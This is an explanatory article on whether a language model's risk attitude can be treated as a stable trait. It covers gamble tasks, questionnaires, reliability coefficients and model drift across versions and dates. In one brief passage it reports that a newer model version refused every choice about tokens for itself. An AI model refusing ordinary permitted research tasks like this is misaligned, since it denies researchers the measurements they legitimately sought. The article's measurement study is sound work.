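# Psychometric criteria for treating a language model's risk attitude as a stable trait

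## Risk attitudes, how they are measured, and what calling one a trait asserts

A risk attitude is the degree to which a chooser prefers or avoids uncertain outcomes, given the chooser's beliefs about the odds and payoffs. Economists and psychologists have long measured risk attitudes in people with gambles, games and questionnaires. More recently, researchers have given the same tests to large language models and described particular models as risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking. These labels are of practical interest because they might predict a model's behavior, such as how much risk it will take when managing someone's savings. A label can do this only if it describes a lasting property of the model rather than an effect of the test, its wording or chance variation in a single answer. Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has criteria for distinguishing a lasting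 property from these effects.

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave nine models choices between a guaranteed number of play-money tokens and a coin flip for 20 tokens or none. When the tokens went to a person, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 tended to take the guaranteed amount once it reached about eight. Offered nine, it would normally turn down a gamble that pays ten on average. That choice is cautious, but it is compatible with several different facts about the model. The model may be cautious in general. It may be more careful with other people's property than with its own. It may favour whichever option comes first in the prompt, or it may give the opposite answer if asked the same question again.

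### Certainty equivalents and risk premiums

The coin flip has an expected value of 10 tokens: half of 20 plus half of 0. Its certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a chooser finds exactly as good as the gamble. For a risk-neutral chooser that amount is 10. A lower figure indicates risk aversion, since the chooser gives up some average payoff to escape the uncertainty, and a higher figure indicates risk seeking. The risk premium is the gap between the two:

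risk premium = expected value − certainty equivalent

When choosing for a person, Claude Opus 5 had a certainty equivalent of 7.98 tokens and so a risk premium of 2.02, about a fifth of the expected value. A positive premium here means risk aversion, but in an experiment on the size of the stakes, Mikaelson and colleagues subtract the expected value from the certainty equivalent, so risk aversion comes out negative.

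Researchers infer the certainty equivalent from many small choices. In the basic version of the token task, the model reads that it is playing a choice game, sees a sure option and the gamble, and must reply with the letter A or B. The sure amount runs from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one, and each of the eleven versions goes to the model 50 times. Every answer is a separate run, meaning a fresh answer with no memory of earlier ones. The researchers then fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the share of sure choices at each sure amount *x*:

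P(sure) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

The estimated certainty equivalent is *x* = −a/b, the point where the curve crosses one half. The one-token steps limit its precision. A model that always gambles rather than take a sure 9 and always accepts a sure 10 gets an estimate of about 9.5, which the researchers rightly count as risk-neutral. When Claude Opus 5 chose tokens for itself, its certainty equivalent was 9.10, less than half a token below that estimate. When it chose for a person, its caution amounted to one and a half tokens.

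A low certainty equivalent can come from a dislike of uncertainty itself or from each further unit of the good being worth less than the one before, and the gamble alone does not separate the two. Suppose a chooser values *x* tokens at √x and maximises expected value on that scale. The gamble is then worth half of √20, about 2.24, which is also the value of 5 sure tokens. The certainty equivalent has dropped from 10 to 5 without any separate aversion to risk. Economists often combine both sources in one number. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), for example, fits a model with constant relative risk aversion, in which *x* is worth x^(1−r)/(1−r) and a larger *r* means more caution; a certainty equivalent of 7.98 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.25. Mikaelson and colleagues decline to fit such a curve, arguing that research so far does not support one stable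 utility function across models. They also point out that a cautious result is harder to interpret than a risk-neutral one. When a model maximises the plain number of tokens, and nobody has a reason to think later tokens are worth more than earlier ones, risk neutrality is the natural interpretation.

### The main tests

The procedure with the rising sure amount is called a multiple price list. Experimenters who study people sometimes show the whole list at once and ask where the respondent would switch. For most of their tasks, Mikaelson and colleagues put each comparison in its own prompt, so that the model can't judge an offer against the range of other offers, and they swap the order of the two options. All their gambles have even odds, so the results don't show how the same models would treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, which is the case many people worry about.

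The Columbia Card Task uses 32 face-down cards, a known number of which carry a large loss and end the round. Each of the others adds a fixed gain, and the number of cards a person turns over measures their risk-taking. People play either a "hot" version, turning over one card at a time with feedback, or a "cold" version, choosing the number of cards in advance. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, gave the cold version to four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They read the probability that each model assigned to each possible number of cards, without having it write an answer, and used the log-odds of turning over more than 16 as the score.

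In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump adds money to a balloon that bursts at an unknown point, and a burst wipes out that balloon's money. The usual human score is the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst. *CogBench* (2024), a collection of laboratory tasks for language models, keeps the sequential game, with ten balloons in each of three categories. The chance of bursting starts at 1/128, 1/32 or 1/8, depending on the category, and rises with each pump. Kocielnik and colleagues instead ask for a number of pumps in advance and again read probabilities. Balloon task results from two papers can therefore measure rather different quantities. The words "given what the chooser believes" in the definition of a risk attitude also matter here, because the balloon task, unlike a price list, does not state the odds. A model that stops early may dislike risk, or it may just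 expect an early burst.

The Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale (DOSPERT) is a questionnaire. In its revised form, respondents rate from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to do each of 30 risky things in the ethical, financial, health, recreational and social domains. Psychologists built it on the finding that a person's willingness to take risks can differ between these domains. *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models* (Zeng, 2024) used a 50-item version with a five-point scale. The items include smoking a pack of cigarettes a day and sharing a flat with a stranger, which a language model cannot do, so its ratings can only describe imagined conduct.

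*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, by Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), has the widest coverage so far. They tested 56 models on 24 risk instruments from a large study of people, including both questionnaires and behavioural tasks, and presented each item in a fresh context.

### Four claims in one word

A trait is a lasting property of the respondent that shows in its behaviour across occasions, wordings and tasks. Psychologists contrast it with a state, a temporary condition such as a bad mood. For language models, the word "trait" need not imply an inner life. The review *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses "construct" for a systematic pattern in outputs, without reference to experience. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) sets a stricter condition by adopting the causal theory of validity,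 under which a score measures an attribute only if the attribute exists in the respondent and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score.

Even on the thinner reading, calling a model's risk attitude a trait makes four claims, and each has its own criterion.

1. The score repeats. A second administration of the same test gives about the same result. The criterion is test–retest reliability.
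2. The score survives rewording. Versions of the test that differ only in irrelevant details agree, which is parallel-forms reliability.
3. The score carries over to other tasks. A model that is cautious with lotteries is also cautious with cards and balloons, compared with other models. Agreement between different measures of one property is convergent validity.
4. The score is not some other property under a new name, such as skill at arithmetic, obedience or a habit of picking option A. The criterion is discriminant validity, low agreement between measures of different properties.

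A fifth criterion, internal consistency, is how closely the items of a single test agree. It helps determine whether adding up the item scores makes sense, but it does not by itself establish any of the four claims.

Some of these claims can easily hold when others fail. A model that always picks option A will get the same score every time, and a researcher will notice the problem only by swapping the options. A model that calculates expected values and picks the larger will also repeat its score, and it will choose consistently across rewordings and many different lotteries. Discriminant validity concerns whether that consistency reflects a risk attitude or a calculating procedure.

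Zeng tested repeatability by giving six models the same questionnaire five times. On a scale with a maximum of 100, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 38.8 and the small Llama 3.2-3b averaged 60.9, while the standard deviation over the five repeats was between 0.4 and 2.2 points. Zeng concluded that the models have a "relatively stable risk trait". The differences between models are larger than the variation between repeats, so the claim that the score is repeatable seems sound for these models and this wording. But a general tendency to give high or low ratings would produce the same numbers. Repeating one questionnaire cannot rule that out, and it does not show how the models would choose between lotteries.

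### True score, error and reliability

Classical test theory, the oldest formal account of reliability, splits an observed score *O* into a true score *T* and an error *E*:

O = T + E

*Functional Thought Experiments* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2002) explains that the equation is empty until error is defined. Borrowing from astronomy, the theory defines the true score as the average that endless independent repetitions of the same measurement would give. Astronomers can come close to such repetition, but psychologists cannot, because people remember, learn and get tired. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, who systematised the theory in 1968, therefore relied on a thought experiment. An interviewer asks Mr. Brown whether he favours the United Nations, erases any effect the question had on him, asks again, and repeats this many times. The proportion of favourable answers estimates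 his true score.

The brainwashing in the Mr. Brown example is nearly routine with a language model. Each new run keeps nothing from the previous one, so running one prompt 50 times gives something close to Mr. Brown's 50 answers, as long as the provider doesn't change the model between runs. True scores, which are an idealisation for people, are therefore almost observable for a language model. Games such as *CogBench*'s balloon task are an exception, because earlier balloons stay in the model's context and can affect later pumps.

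Reliability is a ratio of variances over a group of respondents. If error is unrelated to the true score, the variance of observed scores is the sum of the two variances, and

reliability = Var(T) / Var(O) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

A value of 1 means all the differences in scores are real differences between respondents, and a value of 0 means they are all error. The intraclass correlation is the usual way to estimate the ratio from repeated runs.

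Reliability depends on differences between respondents, so it describes a test and a panel (the set of models in a study) together. In Mikaelson and colleagues, the certainty equivalents of nine models have a standard deviation of 0.35 tokens when the models choose for themselves and 0.73 when they choose for a person. If these certainty equivalents were true scores and a shorter test added error with a standard deviation of 0.3 tokens in both cases, the shorter test's reliability would be 0.58 for the models' choices for themselves and 0.86 for their choices for a person. Without the mildly risk-seeking Llama 4 Maverick, the 0.58 would fall to 0.23.

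Low reliability also limits later comparisons, because a measure's observed correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. In Lin's example, the reliability is 0.40, so even a perfect relationship would appear as a correlation of at most about 0.63.

A highly reliable test may not measure the trait. The true score *T* is the average score on this test under these conditions, so it includes any steady influence on the responses. Meyer and colleagues split each response into a trait, a response bias and noise. The bias is a tendency to pick one end of the scale, or one option label, whatever the item is about. Because it recurs on every run, it is part of *T*. A test can reach a reliability of 0.95 because the models in the panel differ consistently in how strongly they favor the option labeled B.

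### Who the respondent is

Estimating reliability involves comparing respondents, so a researcher has to decide what counts as a respondent. There are at least four candidates. A model version is a fixed set of trained parameters, such as Claude Opus 5 as Anthropic released it. A model with a system prompt is that version plus standing instructions that the deploying company places before the user's text. A prompted character is the person the model portrays when the instructions describe someone. A single run is one fresh conversation.

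Philosophers disagree about which of these, if any, a user is interacting with. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that it is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, not the abstract model or the hardware it runs on. Keeling and Street (2026) discuss "characters", person-like things that a model simulates and that at least appear to have stable dispositions. Jonathan Birch, whose view they discuss, thinks such characters are projections in the user's mind, because several models may jointly produce one conversation.

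A psychometrician doesn't have to resolve the metaphysics but does have to choose what counts as the respondent, because that choice determines how to interpret the results. On Chalmers's view, fifty fresh runs seem to be fifty short-lived respondents, and agreement among them shows how alike they are. If the respondent is the model version, the same agreement shows how consistent one respondent is. The second interpretation is the relevant one for a statement such as "Claude Opus 5 is risk-averse", which is about the version.

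Confusing the levels leads to mistakes. Lin warns against analysing 1,000 completions from one model as if they were 1,000 participants. The completions may well be independent draws from that model's distribution of answers, but they all come from the same parameters, so treating them as people makes confidence intervals far too narrow. Researchers can also mistakenly credit a model with variety that came from prompting it to play a character. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 20 draws for the same survey persona had a standard deviation of only 0.21 points on the rating scale, and nearly all the spread between artificial respondents came from the persona descriptions.

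### Differences between models and regularity within one

Psychometrics began as the study of individual differences, and most of its statistics describe how people differ from one another. Whether one model is steady is a separate question. Five of the nine models studied by Mikaelson and colleagues had the same certainty equivalent, 9.50, when choosing for themselves. A panel of those five would have a reliability of zero, since there are no differences to detect, even though each model may be perfectly consistent. Models can also differ sharply and repeatably on a questionnaire when no model's score matches its behavior elsewhere.

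A study that finds no trait-like differences between models doesn't show that each model lacks a steady disposition. A model can also be very steady on a test that fails to sort models correctly. Establishing trait-like differences requires testing many models, while establishing that one model is steady requires testing it on many prompts and tasks.

It is hard to assemble a large sample of models. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) tested six models and 100 people on three risk tasks, with 100 trials per model on each task. The trials measure each model's behaviour well, but a correlation across models has a sample size of six. At that size, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, whereas 0.20 is enough with 100 people.

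The models in a panel are also often related. Developers build successive versions with similar data and methods, other groups further train (fine-tune) a published model for their own purposes, and distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". According to work surveyed in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026), student models keep recognisable traces of their teachers, so agreement between models may be inherited. These relationships are not always public. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tested whether developers had trained pairs of models separately, and found that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2.

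Researchers can also estimate how closely models are related from their outputs alone. PhyloLM, which *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses for comparison, treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of the reply as a variant of that gene, then computes a genetic distance between models. This measure is crude for chat models because the first four characters of their replies are mostly part of a polite opening.

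A panel of language models carries less information when some of them are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* includes a collection of 21 models that descend from six separately trained ones, an average of 3.5 per family. In survey statistics, *n* respondents in equal groups of size *m*, with correlation ρ inside each group, carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If risk scores hypothetically correlated at 0.8 within families, the 21 models would be equivalent to about seven independent ones. The 56 models of Meyer and colleagues almost certainly include related models too. Such relatedness weakens the evidence for correlations across the panel, and for any factor analysis based on them, but not for findings about a single named model.

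### Two hard cases

Suppose a provider silently replaces the model behind a product name, and the new model gambles where the old one took the sure amount. If the respondent is the product, its risk attitude was unstable. It is better to treat each version as a separate respondent, because the parameters produce the behaviour and they have changed. Each version's risk attitude may still be stable. But as Lin points out, evidence of reliability then expires with each new version. Scores may happen to carry over. Lin cites a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's personality scores held steady for about four months across two versions. This means that two respondents were similar, and a researcher has to check for such similarity each time the version changes. A new version may also refuse some of the questions. Claude Opus 5 refused none of its 17,750 calls in the battery that Mikaelson and colleagues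 ran, while Opus 5.5 refused all the choices that concerned tokens for itself.

The other case is a model that is cautious under one system prompt and risk-neutral under every other. How to interpret this depends on the prompt. Kocielnik and colleagues wrote one prompt that tells the model to be extremely cautious and another that tells it to take maximum risks. Caution under the first shows that the model follows instructions. That caution may be lasting and general, and a company that deploys the model with that prompt has good reason to measure it, but it belongs to the model and the prompt together. If the prompt never mentions risk and only sets a tone or names an employer, caution that appears with it and vanishes without it fails the rewording criterion for a trait of the version. Leaving out the system prompt does not reveal the model's real attitude, because an empty prompt is one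 more condition, and an unusual one for many deployed models.

A trait can depend somewhat on conditions. Claude Opus 5 had a certainty equivalent of 7.98 tokens when it chose for a person and 9.48 when it chose for another AI system, and a careful human trustee might show the same pattern. This evidence supports a conditional claim, that the model is "cautious on behalf of people". That narrower claim has to pass the same four criteria across other wordings, tasks and goods, with a person always as the recipient.

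## Repeating the test: the same prompt, a new wording, a later date

A language model carries no mood, fatigue or memory from one fresh run to the next, but its answers can still differ. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, attributes these differences to the random choice of tokens, tiny rounding differences in the computation, and providers' unannounced updates. A researcher can also change the wording, wait a few months, or move to a newer model. People call all of these retesting, but they provide different evidence.

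| Procedure | What changes | What agreement shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning one prompt | Chance in producing the answer | The score is precise for this prompt | Whether another wording would give the same score |
| Rewording the prompt | Details that should not matter | The score does not depend on those details | Whether other tasks agree |
| Returning to the same version later | The date, and anything the provider has altered | The old result still describes the service | Whether it will next month |
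| Testing the successor | The model's parameters | Two models behave alike | Whether either one is stable |

With people, a retest always involves a delay, so test–retest reliability covers both noise in the answers and change over time. With a model, a researcher can rerun a prompt a thousand times in an hour, which reveals a lot about the noise but nothing about whether the answers will change by next month. Lin points out that reruns are still needed when the sampling temperature is set to zero, because rounding differences and silent updates remain. Lin suggests 5 to 100 runs, or continuing until the 95 percent confidence interval extends no more than 0.2 points either side of the mean on a five-point scale. Researchers may also want to check that no intermediate software stores and returns old replies, since that would look like perfect reliability.

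### From repeated scores to a coefficient

The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares the variance between models with the variance among runs of the same model:

ICC = V_between / (V_between + V_within)

Suppose each model in a panel takes the test *k* times. MS_within is the variance of the runs around their own model's mean, averaged over the models. MS_between is *k* times the variance of the model means. The usual estimate is

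ICC = (MS_between − MS_within) / (MS_between + (k − 1) × MS_within)

The subtraction corrects for noise that remains in the model means. If the means differ only as much as noise alone would produce, the estimate is around zero.

This coefficient describes a single run. Averaging over *k* runs divides the noise variance by *k*, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average, where *ρ* is the reliability of one run:

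ρ_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

A single-run reliability of 0.40 becomes 0.77 with five runs and 0.97 with fifty. The formula assumes that the errors are independent and that every run measures the same thing, which is reasonable for fresh runs of one prompt. Enough runs can therefore bring the reliability of almost any prompt close to 1, but they don't remove the effects of its particular wording, which recur in every run.

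Parallel-forms reliability treats those peculiarities as error. If a researcher uses *w* wordings with *r* runs of each, the reliability of a model's overall average is

V_model / (V_model + V_wording / w + V_run / (w × r))

V_wording is the extent to which the effect of a change in wording differs between models. Suppose the real differences between models have a standard deviation of 0.35 tokens, and that wording and chance variation between runs each have a standard deviation of 0.30. Fifty runs of one wording give a reliability of 0.57. Five runs of each of ten wordings, also fifty in total, give 0.92. The second design is clearly better for a claim about the model rather than the prompt.

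### Keeping the same rank or the same value

Three models have certainty equivalents of 8, 9 and 10 tokens in March and 9, 10 and 11 in June. The correlation between the two dates is 1 because every model rose by one token. But the second model changed from risk-averse to risk-neutral, and the third from risk-neutral to risk-seeking. The ICC formula above counts this common shift as error and gives 0.60.

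Which kind of stability matters depends on the claim. Saying that a model is more cautious than its competitors is a claim about its rank. A company that wants to know whether a model will give up a gamble worth 10 tokens for a sure 8 needs the actual value of the model's risk attitude, which a correlation does not provide. Research on people mostly reports correlations, and some work on language models does the same. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) had models portray characters in conversations on different topics and measured whether the characters kept their rank order on each personal value. It also measured ipsative stability, which is whether a respondent's own values keep their order. All the models had lower rank-order stability than people do. Because the respondents were characters, the result concerns how well a model keeps several roles distinct and does not bear directly on the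 model's own attitude.

### How well people repeat

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (2025) provides the best human benchmark. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues pooled 358 measures of risk preference taken from 579,114 people in long-running surveys. They sorted the measures into self-reported willingness to take risks (propensity), self-reported frequency of risky activities, and behavioural tasks such as lotteries. Because correlations between two occasions fall as the gap lengthens, they fitted a curve that separates random error from real change in the person. The reliability below is the share of the differences between people that is not random error.

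| Type of measure | Mean reliability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 0.61 | 0.52–0.70 |
| Frequency | 0.60 | 0.42–0.78 |
| Behavioural | 0.25 | 0.17–0.34 |

Reliability varies widely around these averages. Reports of how often people smoke reach 0.91, while reports of ethically risky acts reach only 0.18. Behavioural tasks range from 0.21 for insurance choices to 0.33 for investment. Measures with several items are more reliable than single questions, as Spearman–Brown predicts. This makes the behavioural figure look even worse, because most of those tasks already consist of many trials. By the same formula, matching one propensity measure would take the average of nearly five sessions of a typical behavioural task. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that behavioural tasks need even more trials than people usually get, that their rigid structure may override personal tendencies,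 and that skill with numbers may contaminate the scores.

A language model can easily supply the trials, so a reliability of 0.25 does not justify accepting a noisy model score. A rerun coefficient of 0.98 also does not show that a model has a more stable risk attitude than a person. The human figures come from sittings that were often months or years apart, with real change in the person separated out statistically, while a rerun coefficient comes from repeating one prompt in a single afternoon.

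### Rerunning and rewording the token gamble

Mikaelson and colleagues tested both kinds of reliability on the token gamble, with 50 runs at each of the eleven sure amounts. To test rewording, they wrote 37 structural variants, which rephrase or rearrange the prompt, and 31 semantic variants, which add one sentence that should not matter. They also swapped the order of the options, showed the sure amounts together or in separate prompts, and changed the format of the reply.

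The table below shows results for four frontier models, in tokens. The first row gives a standard deviation, and the other rows give the largest difference between certainty equivalents. For the structural and semantic variants, the differences cover only the 80 percent of results that varied least.

| What changed | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
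| Nothing (reruns) | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.312 |
| Structural variants | 0.004 | 0 | 0 | 0.860 |
| Semantic variants | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.907 |
| Option order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.950 |
| Amounts together or separate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.459 |
| Reply format | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0.431 |

Larger numbers mean less stability, so Claude Opus 5 is the least stable of the four in every row. One sentence in the paper calls it "substantially more stable" than the others, which the figures contradict.

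The rerun figures come from a simulation; the researchers did not give the whole test again. They took the observed share of sure choices at each amount, simulated 50 new answers from it, refitted the curve, and repeated this 2,000 times. The spread of the simulated certainty equivalents is a standard error, which they multiplied by the square root of the number of runs. For Claude Opus 5, dividing 0.312 by √50 gives a standard error of 0.044, so even its certainty equivalent is precise to a few hundredths of a token. The simulation assumes that the next batch of runs would come from the same distribution, so it can't detect a change between one week and the next.

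The 0.312 is not necessarily a defect either, because a chooser who finds 9 sure tokens about as good as the gamble has no reason to answer the same way every time. People also tend to switch gradually from the gamble to the sure amount, while most frontier models switch abruptly.

The effect of option order is harder to excuse. Swapping the two options moved Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 0.950 tokens, about twenty times the standard error. In another of the paper's experiments, where the model chose for itself, its certainty equivalent was only 0.90 tokens below the gamble's expected value. A researcher who used a single order could therefore have found the model clearly cautious or hardly cautious, depending on which order they used. Presenting each choice in both orders, as the later experiments do, balances out this effect, but it doesn't settle whether to show the amounts together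 or separately, which had an even larger effect.

Some of the rewordings are more relevant to the choice than others. One group of structural variants includes the sentence "YOUR goal is to maximize YOUR Tokens", which is arguably an instruction to be risk-neutral. Some of the semantic variants mention that a financial advisor will review the answer, or hint at what others chose. A careful person might reasonably respond to these changes, so part of the 0.860 and 0.907 may reflect a sensible reading of the prompt. Sampling noise explains very little of either figure, since it alone would spread the middle 80 percent of the variants by only about a tenth of a token.

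### Perfect repetition with a reliability of zero

Results for three of the four models barely changed under any of these variations. A panel of such models can still have a reliability near zero if the models hardly differ from one another, as with the five that shared a certainty equivalent of 9.50.

Suppose every model in a panel has a true certainty equivalent close to 9.5 tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.01 between models. Suppose also that each pass through the test adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, about the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. The single-pass reliability is then 0.01² / (0.01² + 0.03²), or 0.10. If the true values were identical, the reliability would be zero with any amount of noise and undefined (zero divided by zero) with none. Psychometricians call this lack of differences between respondents restricted range.

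Averaging more runs can raise the reliability coefficient without making the test more useful. In the same example, averaging fifty runs raises the coefficient from 0.10 to 0.85. The test would then rank the models quite dependably, but by differences of a hundredth of a token, which no user would notice. It is therefore worth reporting the variation within each model, in tokens, alongside the coefficient.

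Some of the agreement near 9.5 comes from the one-token steps, which give the same estimate to every model that switches between 9 and 10. The 95 percent interval around that estimate is 9.02 to 9.98. Two models with true values of 9.1 and 9.9 would look identical, and a model whose switching point varied between those values would look stable. Finer steps between 9 and 10 would help with both problems, as would a gamble on which the models differ more. When the tokens go to a person, for example, the certainty equivalents of the nine models in the main panel range from 7.76 to 9.58.

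### A coin that passes the test

If a model ignores the amounts and picks the sure option with a fixed probability of 50 percent, its share of sure choices in 550 answers will be about 0.50, with a standard error of about 0.02, so two batches of that size will almost always agree to within 0.06. If we add two similar models, one that picks the sure option 30 percent of the time and one that picks it 70 percent of the time, the reliability of the share of sure choices across the three models is above 0.98, even though none of them compares payoffs with probabilities.

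The coefficient is correct, since the three probabilities are lasting properties that distinguish the models, but the probabilities aren't risk attitudes. Two further checks show this. Individual answers from the 50 percent model agree with each other only half the time. The share of sure choices also stays flat as the sure amount rises from 5 to 15 tokens, whereas any chooser who wants tokens should accept 15 more readily than 5. With a flat line, the certainty equivalent −a/b has a denominator near zero and varies widely from batch to batch. The same data can look very stable or very unstable, depending on which score the researcher calculates.

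A model that always chooses option A can produce the same pattern. If the sure option comes first in half of the prompts, the model takes it exactly half the time at every amount. Balancing the order keeps this habit from biasing the average toward either option, but the result looks like indifference. To distinguish the habit from indifference, a researcher has to look at the results for each order separately.

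### When the model can read its earlier answers

A model has no memory between runs, but within a single conversation it can read everything that came before. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave personality questionnaires to open-weight models, usually asking all the questions in one conversation. They shuffled the questions into 250 orders and, separately, reworded them in 100 ways. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to individual questions had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Most of the experiments used a temperature of zero, so random sampling does not explain the variation.

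The figure applies to single questions, so it is less damaging to a trait claim than it sounds. A typical score on their main questionnaire averages about nine questions, and if the errors were independent, the score's standard deviation would be only about 0.1. The errors may not be independent, because shuffling the questions also changes which earlier answers the model sees. Tosato and colleagues compared runs with and without the earlier questions and answers, and found that this history made models above 50 billion parameters more consistent and smaller ones much less consistent. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, in *CAPE*, also found that conversational history made answers more consistent, which they attribute to learning from the context. This consistency is weak evidence for a trait, because a model that copies the pattern of its earlier answers will give consistent answers whatever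 the first one was.

Evidence is mixed on whether models score consistently when a personality test is repeated. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated and reworded questionnaires in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, and found that models' scores varied more than people's in both cases. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found very little variation over five trials under neutral conditions, but scores moved when the prompt placed the model in a particular location or described an event. For AutoGen, a framework for running models as agents, conscientiousness fell by nearly 20 points in several locations. A small spread over neutral reruns is evidently a poor predictor of how far a change of setting will move the score.

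Longer conversations can also shift scores that barely vary across fresh runs. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models portrayed patients and filled in a symptom questionnaire. Across 50 independent runs, 30 percent of the combinations of question and condition produced the same score every time. But after nine exchanges of neutral dialogue, symptom scores rose in four of five models. *Stable Personas* (2026) instead found that self-reports hardly changed between the 6th and 18th turns, while outside ratings of the same characters declined. *Persistent Personas* (2026) likewise found that assigned characters fade over long dialogues, and the answers become more like those the model gives without a character.

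None of these three studies measured risk attitudes, and a model without an assigned role has no persona to drift from. But they do show that close agreement across fifty fresh runs can be a poor guide to the fiftieth turn of one conversation. Someone who manages a portfolio with a language model would care about those later turns. To test whether a risk attitude holds through a conversation, a researcher could present the token gamble at several points in otherwise neutral conversations, using a separate copy of the conversation each time so that one answer cannot influence the next.

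### The same version, months later

Providers often offer a dated snapshot, a version whose name is supposed to refer to one fixed model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) had GPT-4.1 decide whether to invest in a startup and how much, varying the founder's name and university. Facchini tested the same dated snapshot with identical prompts in September 2025 and September 2026, and again five weeks later to see how much the results moved over a short interval.

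The pattern of preferences changed over the year. The advantage for founders from elite universities shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amount invested, and an advantage of 0.30 for founders with French names disappeared. None of the nine effects changed detectably in the five-week retest, but four of them moved at least four times as much over the year as they had over the five weeks. A joint test across all nine effects was significant (p = 0.005). When Facchini treated the founders' names as the units, no single effect remained significant after correction for multiple tests, so the evidence supports a change in the overall pattern better than a change in any particular effect.

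GPT-4.1 invested in every startup on both dates. If the study had recorded only yes or no, the model would have seemed perfectly stable, much as one-token steps can hide movement between 9 and 10. The experiment measured bias, not risk attitude, but coarse measures can hide changes in either.

Other studies have found larger changes over shorter periods. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), a coupling score for a dated GPT-4o snapshot averaged 1.176 in May 2026 but was exactly zero in all eight repetitions in June. The paper concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared June and August results from one fixed model version and found changes that a single overall score could have missed: one component of the bias halved while another stayed exactly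 the same, the model began to refuse two of the questions, and the share of runs in which it reasoned before answering changed.

It is hard to say how common such changes are. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) tracked the length of answers from 40 supposedly frozen models and found only 8 stable by its criterion. Some of the models may have changed, but the answers came from ordinary use, where the questions changed too. The statistical controls covered question length and whether the question was in English, so they may have missed other changes in what people asked. Facchini's results are better evidence that something changed because the prompts were identical, but they don't show whether the provider altered the model or only how it served the model.

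To interpret a difference between dates, a researcher has to know how much two batches from an unchanged model would differ. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this comparison a null test. If a certainty equivalent has a standard error of 0.044 tokens on each date, the difference has a standard error of 0.062. A shift of 0.05 tokens could then easily be sampling noise, while a shift of 0.5 would need an explanation. Kaplan also recommends stating how large a change the study could have missed. A finding of "no significant change" is informative only if the study could have detected a change large enough to matter.

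### What a successor inherits

Of the four models that Facchini tested in 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later, so a retest of the other three had to use their successors. The successors also favoured founders from elite universities, but by different amounts, and for one of them the preference affected whether it invested but not how much. So the direction of an effect may carry over to a successor even if its size does not.

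The longest series on risk attitudes comes from Mikaelson and colleagues, who tested fifteen OpenAI models, three sizes from each of five generations. They varied only the order, presentation and reply format, and whether the model explained its reasoning first. The certainty equivalent of the full-size models rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, so upgrading would have removed nearly all of GPT-4.1's caution. The smaller models changed less regularly. The mid-sized model went from 7.23 to 10.02 between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and the smallest one fell from 8.97 to 7.06 by GPT-5.4.

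Newer and larger models were generally more stable under both reruns and rewordings, with some exceptions around GPT-5.4. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of risk neutrality. Because this restricts the range of scores, a panel of these three could well have a lower reliability coefficient than a panel of their less stable predecessors.

Similar averages do not guarantee similar answers. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026), Gemini classified 7 of 12 mathematics tasks correctly both before and after an update from 2.5 Flash to 3 Flash, but not the same seven. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked normal until 90 percent of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A successor that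 matches the old risk score with reasoning on may therefore still choose differently when an operator turns reasoning off to save money, so the retest should cover both settings.

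## What sampling temperature does to a reliability figure

How much a model's answers vary between reruns depends partly on a number that the researcher or the provider chooses. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each one it computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could produce next. A sampling rule converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token. The sampling temperature *T* sets how random the draw is. If token *i* has score u_i, then

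P(i) = exp(u_i / T) / Σ_j exp(u_j / T)

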